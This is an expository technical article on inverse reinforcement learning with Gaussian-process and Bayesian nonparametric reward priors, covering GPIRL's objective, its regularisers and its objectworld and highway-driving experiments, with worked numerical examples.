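# Gaussian-process and Bayesian nonparametric reward priors for inverse reinforcement learning

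## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and what a nonparametric prior is

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation, from observed behaviour and a model of the environment. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, introduced the problem to machine learning as a way to teach a machine a skill that a person can demonstrate, and to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. Control theorists and economists had asked versions of the question long before. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the economists' work with the machine-learning work and find nearly the same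 mathematics in both. As an example of IRL at large scale, they cite a Google Maps team that fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips.

Most early methods assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features a designer had listed, and learned only the weights. From about 2011, several research groups kept the probabilistic framework of IRL but put a prior distribution on the form of the reward itself, so that they could infer from the demonstrations how complicated the reward had to be.

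### The decision process and its inverse

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function r. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value V(s) is the expected total reward from following it from state s onwards, with each step counting γ times as much as the step before. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step for ever gives a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

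The value of a single action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards, is

Q⋆(s,a) = r(s) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) max Q⋆(s′,a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. An optimal policy picks the action with the highest Q⋆ in every state.

In IRL the observer has all of this except r. The observer also has demonstrations (also called trajectories), which are recorded sequences of states and the actions taken in them, and usually features, which are measurable properties of a state such as the distance to the nearest police car. The task is to find an r that explains the actions. Many papers let the reward depend on the state alone, as in the formula above. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives the practical reason that demonstrations usually carry little information about the worth of individual actions, and a reward with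 a separate number for every action would overfit.

### Why behaviour leaves the reward open

If r is the same number everywhere, every policy collects the same total and is therefore optimal, so a constant reward is consistent with whatever the demonstrator did. This is the simplest sign that the problem has no unique answer. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even an observer who watches an optimal agent in any number of environments cannot rule out the constant reward.

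Amin and Singh separate this from two other sources of ambiguity. The first is the reward's scale and offset. Multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, changes no optimal policy in any environment, so rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) on four states describe the same incentives. Amin and Singh reasonably regard this ambiguity as harmless. The second is more serious, because rewards that describe different incentives can make the same behaviour optimal in the environment where the demonstrator was observed. Ramachandran and Amir give an example with four states, in which the demonstrator keeps returning to a state s1 that leads at random to s1, s2 or s3. The demonstrator could be returning because s1 itself has a high reward, or because s2 or s3 does and s1 leads there.

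Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose the environments can resolve this last ambiguity with a small (logarithmic) number of well-chosen experiments, if any transition probabilities are allowed. Someone with a fixed archive of taxi routes can't run such experiments. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), the usual solution has been to add assumptions until only one reward is left. Ng and Russell used a heuristic, choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin.

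The Bayesian alternative is to state the preference openly as a prior P(r), a probability for each reward function before any data come in, and to combine it with the demonstrations D by Bayes' rule:

P(r|D) ∝ P(D|r) · P(r).

The left-hand side is the posterior. Some methods look for its most probable point, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Others draw samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which makes a long series of small random changes to r and accepts or rejects each one. Ramachandran and Amir proposed this framework for IRL. They also showed that when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's heuristic returns the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior, which favours rewards near zero in most states.

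Ramachandran and Amir's standard priors (uniform, Gaussian, Laplace, Beta) treat the reward of each state as an independent draw. This is convenient but seriously limiting. On a 32 × 32 grid, the prior covers 1,024 independent rewards, so learning that one cell has a high reward gives no information about another cell that looks just like it. Ramachandran and Amir recognised this problem, and for an adventure game they tried a prior from physics in which neighbouring states have correlated rewards. A Gaussian process takes the idea of correlated rewards much further.

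### Two models of an imperfect demonstrator

Bayes' rule also needs the likelihood P(D|r), the probability of the recorded actions if r were the true reward. Nearly all the methods here assume a soft-optimal demonstrator, who chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value, so better actions are more likely but worse ones still occur. This allows for human mistakes, whereas a likelihood that gave every suboptimal action zero probability would rule out the true reward after a single mistake. Two versions of this model are in use.

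The maximum-entropy (MaxEnt) version defines the values through a "soft" Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a)

P(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

The sum in the second line is over actions, and its logarithm is a smooth approximation to the maximum. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011) use this form in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, partly because they can differentiate the likelihood and maximise it by gradient ascent.

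Bayesian IRL (BIRL) uses the ordinary optimal values Q⋆ and a confidence parameter η:

P(a|s) = exp(η Q⋆(s,a)) / Σ exp(η Q⋆(s,a′)).

Suppose a demonstrator chooses once between two actions worth 1 and 0. In the MaxEnt form, V = log(e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 1.31, so the better action has probability exp(1 − 1.31) ≈ 0.73 and the worse one 0.27. The BIRL form gives the same probabilities at η = 1. At η = 3 they become about 0.95 and 0.05, and at η = 0 the two actions are equally likely. In either form, the probability of a whole data set, given the states visited, is the product of the probabilities of the recorded actions.

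The BIRL and MaxEnt forms make different predictions when actions affect which choices come later. Suppose that one action leads to a state with two further options worth 1 each, and another leads to a state with options worth 1 and 0, with no discounting. The best continuation is worth 1 either way, so the BIRL demonstrator chooses each action 50% of the time. The soft values are log(2e) ≈ 1.69 and log(e + 1) ≈ 1.31, so the MaxEnt demonstrator chooses the first action 59% of the time, because either option in the first state is worth 1. Rawat and Rust describe the difference as one between optimisation error and a consistent model of random choice. The BIRL demonstrator plans as though its later moves will be perfect, even though they won't be, while the MaxEnt demonstrator's plan allows for their randomness. Which model better describes people is an empirical question, and the answer may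 well differ between a taxi driver and a person steering a toy car on a screen.

Doubling every reward doubles every Q⋆, which has the same effect on behaviour as doubling the confidence parameter η, so we can infer only the product of η and the reward's scale from behaviour. The MaxEnt form has no η, so the reward's scale sets the confidence instead.

Does a noisy demonstrator at least remove the ambiguity? Partly. Under either form a constant reward predicts evenly random choices (as long as each state offers the same number of actions), so a demonstrator with clear preferences refutes it. But Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that a great deal of freedom is left. Let the reward depend on both state and action. For a soft-optimal agent, and for any function v on the states that one cares to name, exactly one reward produces the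 observed policy and has v as its value function:

r(s,a) = log P(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) + v(s).

(They allow any noise level; here it is 1.) Counting the unknowns makes the result less surprising. With 1,024 states and 5 actions, the reward has 5,120 unknown entries. The policy supplies only 4,096 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The missing 1,024 are the values v. Setting v to zero gives the reward log P(a|s), which fits the behaviour perfectly but is close to useless because it only restates what the demonstrator did. As Rawat and Rust note, predictions from such a reward can fail once the transition probabilities change.

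Levine and colleagues remark that a complete stochastic policy determines the reward uniquely. Given this theorem, the remark holds only for suitably restricted rewards, such as their own, which depends on the state alone. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour determines a state-only reward up to an added constant when the transition probabilities meet a certain condition. The condition fails if, for instance, all actions lead to the same states with the same probabilities, because the agent's choices then give no information about which states it prefers. These results all assume that the observer knows the whole policy. A few dozen short demonstrations cover only a small part of the state space, so the estimated reward elsewhere depends on the prior. Levine and colleagues note that one could maximise their likelihood directly, with a separate reward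 value for each state, but the resulting reward would be unlikely to have any meaningful structure or to carry over to a new environment.

### What a weighted sum of features cannot express

The traditional source of structure is the linear reward

r(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … ,

where φ(s) is the list of features of state s and w the list of weights to learn. A handful of weights replaces thousands of free numbers, and evidence about one state now bears on every state with similar features. The price is that each feature must contribute the same amount regardless of the others.

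Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, test their method on a reward that breaks this rule, adapted from one by Levine and colleagues. Coloured objects are scattered on a grid. The reward is 1 near objects of both colour A and colour B, −2 near colour A alone, and 0 everywhere else. Suppose the features are "near A" and "near B", each 1 or 0, plus a constant. In any weighted sum of these features, the values for "both" and "neither" have the same total as the values for "A alone" and "B alone". The true rewards total 1 for the first pair and −2 for the second, so no choice of weights can reproduce them. The table shows the closest fit by least squares, with equal weight on the four cases.

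| State | True reward | Closest weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Near A and B | 1 | 0.25 |
| Near A alone | −2 | −1.25 |
| Near B alone | 0 | 0.75 |
| Near neither | 0 | −0.75 |

The fit gets the order wrong where it matters most. An agent that follows it will settle beside a lone B and ignore the only place that pays. (IRL methods fit actions and never see the rewards, so their weights would come out somewhat differently, but no weights escape the constraint.)

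With a third feature, "near A and near B", weights of −2, 0 and 3 reproduce the true reward exactly. But a designer has to think of that feature. Each yes-or-no feature can appear in a conjunction as it is, appear negated, or be left out, so ten features allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. A designer who could pick out the few that matter would already know most of the reward's structure.

### Three priors without a fixed size

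A nonparametric prior has parameters, but their effective number is not fixed and can grow as needed to fit the data. Three such priors recur in IRL, and they relax different parts of the model.

A Gaussian process (GP) is for an unknown shape. It is a distribution over functions, with the property that the function's values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. If u lists the rewards at n points in feature space, its log density (with mean zero) is

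log p(u) = −½ uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ log|K| − (n/2) log 2π,

where K is the table of covariances that a kernel k supplies. A common kernel is k(x,x′) = β exp(−½ Σ λᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²). Its hyperparameters are β, the overall variance of the reward, and one weight λᵢ for each feature. States with similar features get similar rewards, and a feature with weight zero drops out. With a single feature and β = λ = 1, the rewards of two states have covariance 0.61 if they lie one unit apart and 0.01 if they lie three units apart. So if one state is known to have reward 2, the best guess is about 1.2 for the nearer of two others and practically zero for the farther. No formula for the reward appears anywhere. The four cases in the table sit at four different points of feature space, and a GP can give each of them its own value. Levine and colleagues built Gaussian-process IRL (GPIRL) on this prior.

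A Dirichlet process (DP) is for an unknown number of rewards. Demonstrations often come from several people, and nobody may have recorded who produced which. A DP mixture has two ingredients: a base distribution G₀, from which each new reward function comes, and a concentration parameter α. The grouping that it implies is the Chinese restaurant process (CRP), in which customers enter one by one and either join an occupied table or start a new one. For the m-th demonstration,

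P(join group k) = nₖ / (m − 1 + α) and P(start a new group) = α / (m − 1 + α),

where nₖ is the number of demonstrations already in group k. Suppose that α = 1 and that nine demonstrations have formed groups of six and three. The tenth joins the larger group with probability 0.6 and the smaller with 0.3, and it opens a third group with probability 0.1. Large groups attract newcomers, yet the door never quite closes: at α = 1 the expected number of groups is about 2.9 for 10 demonstrations and 5.2 for 100. These are the odds before anyone looks at the actions, and the likelihood then pulls together demonstrations that the same reward explains well. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, combine this prior with the BIRL likelihood in a method called DPM-BIRL.

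An Indian buffet process (IBP) is for an unknown number of features. Under the CRP each customer sits at one table, whereas at the buffet each customer may take many dishes. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean α. The i-th customer takes each dish already sampled with probability ζ/i, where ζ is the number of earlier customers who took it, and then tries a Poisson number of new dishes with mean α/i. The record of who took what is a binary matrix Z with one row for each of M customers and no limit on the columns. Its probability is the limit, as the number of columns K grows without bound, of

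P(Z|α) = ∏ (α/K) Γ(ζₖ + α/K) Γ(M − ζₖ + 1) / Γ(M + 1 + α/K),

with one factor for each column k, where ζₖ is the column's total and Γ the gamma function, which extends the factorial. At α = 2, ten customers can expect to try about six dishes between them. In Choi and Kim's feature-construction method (BNP-FIRL) the customers are atomic features, the yes-or-no properties that the designer supplies, and the dishes are composite features, logical conjunctions of the atomic ones. A column with a 1 in the rows "near A" and "near B" is the missing feature from the table, and the reward goes back to being a weighted sum.

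The prior in each of these methods removes only some restrictions. GPIRL assumes one reward function behind all the demonstrations and takes the list of features as given. DPM-BIRL allows many reward functions, but in its experiments each is a weighted sum of fixed features, so none could represent the A-and-B reward unless the conjunction were supplied as a feature. BNP-FIRL finds conjunctions itself, but only from properties the designer supplied, and it also assumes a single reward function.

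### Scoring a learned reward

Comparing a learned reward with the true one number by number would be unfair, given that shifting or rescaling a reward changes nothing of substance. The usual score is the expected value difference (EVD): how much true reward an agent loses by following the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. Write r for the true reward, r̂ for the learned one and π(r̂) for the policy that is optimal under r̂. Then

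EVD = (value of the optimal policy under r) − (value of π(r̂) under r),

and lower is better. In the example with colours A and B, let an agent start near both, at γ = 0.9, with a lone B one step away. Staying put earns 10 in total. An agent with the weighted-sum reward from the table collects 1, walks to the lone B and earns nothing more, for an EVD of 9.

An expected value difference (EVD) of zero means that the learned reward leads to the right behaviour in the environment tested, but the reward may still be wrong because several rewards can share an optimal policy. Computing the EVD also requires knowing the true reward, so it can only be used in simulations. With real taxi drivers, researchers have to test how well the learned reward predicts their routes instead.

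A learned reward is less likely to score well by luck in a transfer test, which applies it, as a function of the features, to new environments that share those features but supplied no demonstrations. If every spot near both A and B in the training grid also happened to be near a yellow object, a reward for being near yellow would score well there but fail once the objects moved. Levine and colleagues score each learned reward on four additional random environments and repeat every test eight times. Choi and Kim (2013) use ten training environments with ten transfer environments for each. On the object grids, the objects move between environments but the rules of movement stay the same, including a 30% chance that a step goes astray. The test is therefore a good check on whether a method found the right features, but a weak check on whether its reward would still work if the effects of actions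 changed.

EVD figures from different papers are not directly comparable, partly because the papers combine losses across states differently. Choi and Kim (2013) average the loss over all states. Choi and Kim (2012) weight each state by the probability of starting there, then average over demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir's experiments use a forerunner of EVD, "policy loss", summed over states. If a learned policy loses 9 from each of 5 states on a 100-state grid and nothing from the other 95, the average over states is 0.45 and the sum is 45. Weighted by starting probability, the loss is between 0 and 9, depending on where the agent starts. The size of the true reward and the discount factor also affect the scale. Levine and colleagues plot their object-grid results on an axis that runs to 30, while Choi and Kim's 2012 grid results fit on one that stops at 1.5, but this difference is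 not evidence that the 2012 method is better.

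## Gaussian-process inverse reinforcement learning (GPIRL)

People usually use a Gaussian process for regression, to estimate a function everywhere from measurements at a few points, such as the temperatures at forty weather stations. In IRL the observer has no measurements of the reward, only the demonstrator's actions, and each action depends on the rewards of all the states that the demonstrator might reach afterwards.

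Levine and colleagues handle the missing reward measurements by treating them as unknowns. GPIRL starts with a guess at the reward at a limited number of points in feature space, called inducing points. The GP extends this guess to every state, and the MaxEnt likelihood gives the probability of the recorded actions if that were the demonstrator's reward. An optimiser adjusts the guessed rewards and the kernel's hyperparameters together, balancing the fit to the actions against the reward's plausibility under the prior.

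### The objective

Let u be the list of rewards at the n inducing points and r the list of rewards at all states. Let θ stand for the kernel's hyperparameters, which are the overall variance β and one weight for each feature (the weights form the diagonal of a matrix Λ). By Bayes' rule,

P(u,θ|D) ∝ [ ∫ P(D|r) P(r|u,θ) dr ] · P(u,θ).

The last factor, P(u,θ), is the prior probability of the guess. Inside the integral, P(D|r) is the MaxEnt likelihood and P(r|u,θ) is the GP's prediction for all the states, given the guess. The prediction is Gaussian, with

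mean K⋆ᵀK⁻¹u and covariance K⋆⋆ − K⋆ᵀK⁻¹K⋆,

where K contains the covariances among the inducing points, K⋆ those between the inducing points and the states, and K⋆⋆ those among the states.

The integral is hard to compute because it averages the likelihood over all reward functions that could pass through the guessed values, and each function requires solving the soft Bellman equation separately. On a 32 × 32 grid, the integral has 1,024 dimensions and no closed form.

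Levine and colleagues remove the integral by setting the covariance to zero. For a given u and θ, only one reward function is then possible, namely the mean, and the average over a single possibility is just the likelihood at that point. What remains is a sum of two terms that a computer can evaluate:

log P(D,u,θ) = log P(D | r = K⋆ᵀK⁻¹u) + log P(u,θ).

The first term measures how well the reward explains the actions. The second is the GP log density from the previous section (−½ uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ log|K| plus a constant) plus the log prior on the hyperparameters, log P(θ).

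Setting the conditional variance to zero was already a standard approximation in sparse GP regression, which also uses a small set of points to represent a larger one. Levine and colleagues argue that it suits IRL particularly well because the most likely reward in a new environment has the same form as the mean. If every state is an inducing point, the conditional variance is zero anyway, so the approximation is exact apart from the effect of a small noise term discussed below. With fewer inducing points, the rewards of the other states can't vary independently. If the demonstrator repeatedly goes out of the way to reach one of these states, the method can raise its reward only by raising the values at inducing points with similar features or by changing the kernel.

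There is good reason to put inducing points where the data are. Levine and colleagues use the feature values of all the states that the demonstrations visit, then add random states until they reach a chosen number. In principle, the number of points needs to match only the complexity of the reward, so two well-placed points could represent a reward with two constant regions. But nobody knows in advance where those regions are, so in practice the points have to cover the feature space reasonably well. Using every state is safest, but the optimiser must invert K at each step, which takes time cubic in the number of inducing points.

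A single step of the optimisation goes as follows:

1. Compute K and K⋆ from the current variance and feature weights.
2. Compute the reward of every state, r = K⋆ᵀK⁻¹u.
3. Solve the soft Bellman equation under r to get the probability of each action in each state.
4. Add up the log probabilities of the recorded actions, and add log P(u,θ).
5. Use the derivatives of this total to adjust u, β and Λ together.

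Levine and colleagues repeat these steps with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser. To test how well GPIRL transfers to a new environment, one computes K⋆ for the new states and applies the formula in step 2 with the learned u, β and Λ.

### A reward from two points

Suppose there is one feature, β and its weight are both 1, and there is no noise term. The inducing points lie at 0 and 2, and the optimiser has currently set their rewards to 1 and −1. The covariance between them is exp(−½·2²) ≈ 0.135, so

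K = [1, 0.135; 0.135, 1] and K⁻¹u ≈ (1.157, −1.157).

A state with feature value 0.5 has covariance exp(−½·0.5²) ≈ 0.882 with the first point and exp(−½·1.5²) ≈ 0.325 with the second. Its reward is therefore

0.882 × 1.157 − 0.325 × 1.157 ≈ 0.65.

The table gives the same calculation for other feature values and the standard deviation the GP would assign to each prediction if the method did not set it to zero.

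| Feature value | Reward used by GPIRL | Standard deviation set aside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| 2 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.01 | 1.00 |

The reward passes smoothly from 1 to −1 between the two points and returns to zero, the prior mean, far from both. With more inducing points, the same formula can produce bumps, plateaus and valleys in any number of dimensions.

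### How the method learns which features matter

Suppose the example has a second feature, the distance to an object that the demonstrator doesn't care about. The inducing points are at (0, 0) and (2, 0), with the same rewards as before, and the new state is at (0.5, 3). If the second feature also has weight 1, both covariances shrink by a factor of exp(−½·3²) ≈ 0.011 and the predicted reward falls from 0.65 to 0.007, because the new state is far from both inducing points. With a weight of 0.1, the prediction is 0.41. With a weight of zero, it is 0.65 again, because the kernel no longer depends on the second feature, so the distractor can't affect the reward in any environment.

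The optimiser can find such weights because the GP log density depends on the kernel as well as on u. Take two inducing points that differ only in the distractor, by 3 units. If a reward of 1 at both points best explains the demonstrations, the density of that pair of values is about 5.5 times as high when the distractor's weight is 0.01 as when it is 1, because the smaller weight makes the two rewards strongly correlated under the prior. If the demonstrations called for 1 at one point and −1 at the other, the density would be about 800 million times lower with the weight of 0.01 than with the weight of 1. The prior therefore mildly favours ignoring a feature unless the demonstrations suggest that the reward depends on it, an effect statisticians call automatic relevance determination.

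The weights depend on the units of the features, so they don't directly measure importance. With a weight of 1, rewards become nearly unrelated over a distance of a few units, and with a weight of 0.01, over a few tens of units. Measuring a feature in kilometres instead of metres would require a weight a million times larger to give the same reward.

### Why the objective needs extra penalties

Without further precautions, the objective favours a useless solution in which the reward is zero everywhere. Suppose there are 32 demonstrations of 8 steps each, 5 possible actions and 200 inducing points. A zero reward makes all actions equally likely, so the 256 recorded actions have a log likelihood of −256 × log 5 ≈ −412. This log likelihood cannot exceed zero, so fitting the actions perfectly would raise it by at most 412. But when u is zero, the term −½ uᵀK⁻¹u is also zero, and shrinking the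 variance β from 1 to 0.01 raises −½ log|K| by 100 × log 100 ≈ 460, more than a perfect fit could add. Since β can go on shrinking, the objective has no upper bound.

Shrinking the feature weights has the same effect. As Λ approaches zero, the inducing points become indistinguishable, so K approaches a singular matrix and −½ log|K| again goes to infinity.

Levine and colleagues explain on their conference poster why ordinary GP regression avoids this. In regression the function values come from measurements, which stay fixed when the variance shrinks, so the fitting term penalises the mismatch. The measurement noise also keeps K from becoming singular. In GPIRL the function values are unknown and can shrink along with the variance.

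The remedy has several parts. One is a small amount of noise, placed on the positions of the inducing points in feature space because their rewards are noiseless by definition. If each coordinate has noise variance σ², the expected squared distance between two points grows by 2σ² in every feature, and the kernel becomes

k(xᵢ,xⱼ) = β exp(−½ (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀΛ(xᵢ − xⱼ) − σ² tr(Λ)) for i ≠ j,

where tr(Λ) is the sum of the feature weights. Levine and colleagues fix 2σ² at 0.01. With one relevant feature of weight 1, two inducing points with the same value of that feature then have a correlation of 0.995 instead of exactly 1, and K keeps its inverse. Without the noise, a method that learns to ignore features would break as soon as it succeeded, because points that differ only in ignored features would become identical.

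The noise doesn't help when all the weights or the variance go to zero. For this there is a penalty on the entries of K⁻¹, which become very large when one inducing point is almost a copy of another:

−½ Σ [K⁻¹]ᵢⱼ² = −½ tr(K⁻²).

In the example with 200 inducing points, shrinking β to 0.01 gains 460 from the determinant, but this penalty is then at least a million. (Levine and colleagues call the entries of K⁻¹ partial correlations, but partial correlations as usually defined can't exceed 1. The entries of K⁻¹ are unnormalised and grow without limit.) The penalty depends on where the inducing points are, so choosing different points changes the prior on the kernel. Levine and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the positions are fixed in advance.

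The other hyperparameter penalty encourages sparse feature weights. It subtracts

φ(Λ) = Σ log(Λᵢᵢ + 1).

The penalty on a total weight of 4 is log 5 ≈ 1.6 if one feature has all of it, but 4 × log 2 ≈ 2.8 if four features share it equally. The penalty therefore favours putting large weights on a few features. It also favours a small total weight, so it would not prevent the kernel from collapsing without the penalty on K⁻¹. Levine and colleagues tried other sparsity penalties and report that this one worked best.

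### Abrupt rewards and local optima

The kernel described so far treats a one-unit difference in a feature the same way wherever it occurs. This suits smooth rewards but not a rule such as "within 3 cells of a red object", where the reward jumps at one distance and stays flat on either side. A feature weight large enough to allow the jump also allows wiggles in the flat regions, while one small enough to keep those regions flat blurs the jump.

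Levine and colleagues' answer is to warp each feature before comparing states. They pass it through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with a centre m and a scale ℓ:

w(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − m)/ℓ)).

With m = 3 and ℓ = 0.2, distances of 1 and 2 cells map to almost the same number (0.00005 and 0.007), and so do distances of 4 and 5 (0.993 and 0.99995). If the warped feature has a weight of 16, states 2 and 4 cells from the object have a correlation of 0.0004, so their rewards can be entirely different. States 1 and 2 cells away have a correlation of 0.9997. To separate the states at 2 and 4 cells equally well, the plain kernel would need a weight of about 3.9, which would lower the correlation between the states at 1 and 2 cells to 0.14.

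The method learns the centre and scale of each sigmoid along with its other parameters. It also learns a parameter that increases the noise in the flat tails, where points would otherwise become duplicates. The reward need not follow the sigmoid's shape, because it can still vary nonlinearly in the stretched region around the centre.

The warped kernel makes the optimisation harder. When ℓ is small, the sigmoid is nearly flat except close to its centre. If the true jump is at 6 cells and the centre is at 3 with ℓ = 0.2, moving the centre slightly changes the warped value at 6 by about a millionth of the movement. The derivative with respect to the centre is therefore almost zero, and the optimiser stops at a local optimum. Even with the plain kernel, the objective generally has several peaks once the hyperparameters are free. Levine and colleagues run the optimisation from a few random starting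 points, and report needing these restarts to find a good solution consistently with the warped kernel. They expected more complex kernels to make the problem worse.

### Objectworld

GPIRL's main test was objectworld, the source of the previous section's example with colours A and B. The demonstrator can step in four directions or stay put, and each object has an inner colour and an outer colour, drawn from C possible colours. The reward is positive within 3 cells of outer colour A and 2 cells of outer colour B, negative within 3 cells of A but not within 2 cells of B, and zero elsewhere. The inner colours and any other outer colours are distractors.

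Levine and colleagues specify only the signs of the reward, and later papers chose their own values. *CWAE-IRL* (2019) uses +1 and −1, while Choi and Kim use 1 and −2. Objectworld became a common benchmark partly for practical reasons. *Stochastic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses it instead of the usual physics-based control tasks because a heat map can show the learned reward as it develops.

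The continuous version of the features has 2C numbers for each cell, where C is the number of colours: the distances to the nearest object of each inner and outer colour. The discrete version replaces each distance with N binary features that record whether it is less than 1, less than 2, and so on up to N, the width of the grid. On the 32 × 32 grids in the experiments, two colours give 4 continuous or 128 discrete features. GPIRL used the warped kernel for the continuous version.

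Each demonstration was a path of 8 steps, sampled from the MaxEnt policy under the true reward, so it contained mistakes. Levine and colleagues compared GPIRL with three methods:

- MaxEnt IRL, with a linear reward.
- MaxEnt/Lp, the same method with a Laplace prior that encourages sparse weights.
- FIRL, which Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had introduced a year earlier and which builds features from logical conjunctions but assumes an optimal demonstrator.

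They also ran five older margin-based methods, all of which did worse than these three.

With 16 or more demonstrations, GPIRL consistently reached an EVD of about zero. Sixteen demonstrations contain only 128 actions and visit at most an eighth of the 1,024 states. The other methods improved as the number of demonstrations increased to 128, but GPIRL continued to outperform them.

Another experiment kept the number of demonstrations at 32 and raised the number of colours from 2 to 12. With 12 colours there are 768 discrete features and only 256 recorded actions, and two of those features are enough to express the true reward. GPIRL maintained its performance as distractors were added, including in the transfer tests. On the poster, Levine and colleagues report transfer tests on 10 new grids instead of 4, with the same ranking.

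The comparison with MaxEnt/Lp is the most informative about reward functions. MaxEnt/Lp has the same model of the demonstrator as GPIRL and its own way of discarding irrelevant features, so the remaining gap is mostly due to its linear reward. The gap widened on continuous features because a linear reward can only rise or fall steadily as the distance to a colour grows. The comparison with FIRL is less informative because FIRL treats each action as evidence of a preference. On these noisy demonstrations, it learned an overcomplicated reward under which the mistakes would have been optimal.

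Two aspects of the experiments favoured GPIRL. The demonstrations came from exactly the model of behaviour that its likelihood assumes, though linear MaxEnt had this advantage too. In the tests with continuous features, the warped kernel also suited rewards that jump at thresholds in individual features, as the objectworld reward does, although GPIRL still had to learn which features had thresholds and where.

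Levine and colleagues acknowledge the larger limitation that they chose tasks that are hard for linear methods. They would expect MaxEnt to do about as well as GPIRL when a designer already has features whose weighted sum gives the right reward. They add that designers can rarely be sure of having such features. This is plausible, but the objectworld results don't show how often real rewards are a weighted sum of the available features.

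The original results come from GPIRL's inventors, who also released their MATLAB code. Other groups have since run GPIRL, which provides a check on those results. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) repeats the 32 × 32 test with two colours to compare GPIRL with a neural network. Linear MaxEnt again failed to capture the reward. GPIRL produced a good reward from few demonstrations, while the network needed more to match it. The network also overfitted slightly more as the number of distractors grew.

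*Reward Shaping for Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares GPIRL with another kernel method, KPIRL, and a linear one, PIRL, on a different task with a deliberately nonlinear reward. GPIRL lost the smallest share of the optimal value at every size of state space and every number of demonstrations. KPIRL was typically about 5% behind, and PIRL came last. The comparison was meant to evaluate KPIRL, so it is unlikely to be biased towards GPIRL. But both replications used rewards that linear methods can't represent, so they confirm the result only for this kind of task and don't show how common such tasks are.

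### Highway driving

The other benchmark is a simple driving simulator. The demonstrator drives a car on a three-lane road and can change lanes and travel at up to four times the speed of the other vehicles, which all move at the same constant speed. Each of these vehicles is a car or a motorcycle, and either civilian or police. The features include the distance to the nearest vehicle of each kind, ahead and behind, in various lanes, and the demonstrator's own speed and lane.

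In the main task, the demonstrator drives as fast as possible but does not exceed double the speed of traffic within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. No weighted sum of speed and distance to the police can express this rule, because speed is good on an open road and bad near the police. A linear method can only penalise speed everywhere or penalise being near the police even when the driver is slow.

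The number of demonstrations ranged from 2 to 64, each 32 steps long on a road of 64 car-lengths. With discrete features, GPIRL did modestly better than the other methods on the training road and much better on new roads. The other methods had found rewards that relied on the wrong features but still reproduced good driving on the training road. With continuous features, the linear methods had trouble even on the training road.

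In a second task, the driver avoided going more than twice as fast as traffic when in the rightmost lane, rather than when near the police. The results were similar.

Levine and colleagues also collected demonstrations of the police task from human drivers and used 2 to 16 demonstrations in each test. The drivers made mistakes, but GPIRL still recovered a reward closer to the intended one than the other methods did, with the correct penalty for speeding near the police. GPIRL scored about as well on human demonstrations as on synthetic ones, and Levine and colleagues infer from this that the MaxEnt model describes human error reasonably well.

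This inference seems too strong. The experimenters knew the true reward because the demonstrators were acting out a rule in a toy simulator. A person on a real road has goals that nobody wrote down, and may make systematic mistakes, such as consistently misjudging distances. Also, according to the poster, Levine and colleagues measured the loss on human driving against the stochastic policy under the true reward. This policy earns less than the optimal one, so the measured losses are smaller than they would be against the optimal policy. If the same applies to the figures in the paper, similar scores on human and synthetic driving don't imply equally good rewards. The ranking of the methods would stay the same, because all of them were compared with the same policy.

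### How Bayesian the method is

GPIRL puts a prior on the reward and applies Bayes' rule, but it returns a single MAP estimate of u and θ, or more precisely the best local maximum found across restarts. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the learned reward as the mean of a Gaussian posterior over possible rewards. This is accurate for the final step, but the method discards everything about this posterior except the mean. The Bayesian approach is useful during learning, where it selects features and limits complexity.

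An agent that has only the mean reward can't distinguish a well-supported estimate of 0.65 from a guess. In the table of two inducing points, the prediction at 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.42, so a cautious planner that subtracted two standard deviations from the mean would value the state at −0.20 and might avoid it.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose method does keep an approximate posterior, gives a small example of how this can change an agent's choice. In a gridworld, the demonstrations don't show whether a shortcut to the goal crosses a good or a bad tile. Under the mean reward, the shortcut has a value of 8.0 and the detour has 5.2, so the agent takes the shortcut. If it plans with the mean minus two standard deviations, the shortcut's value falls to 2.7 and the agent takes the detour.

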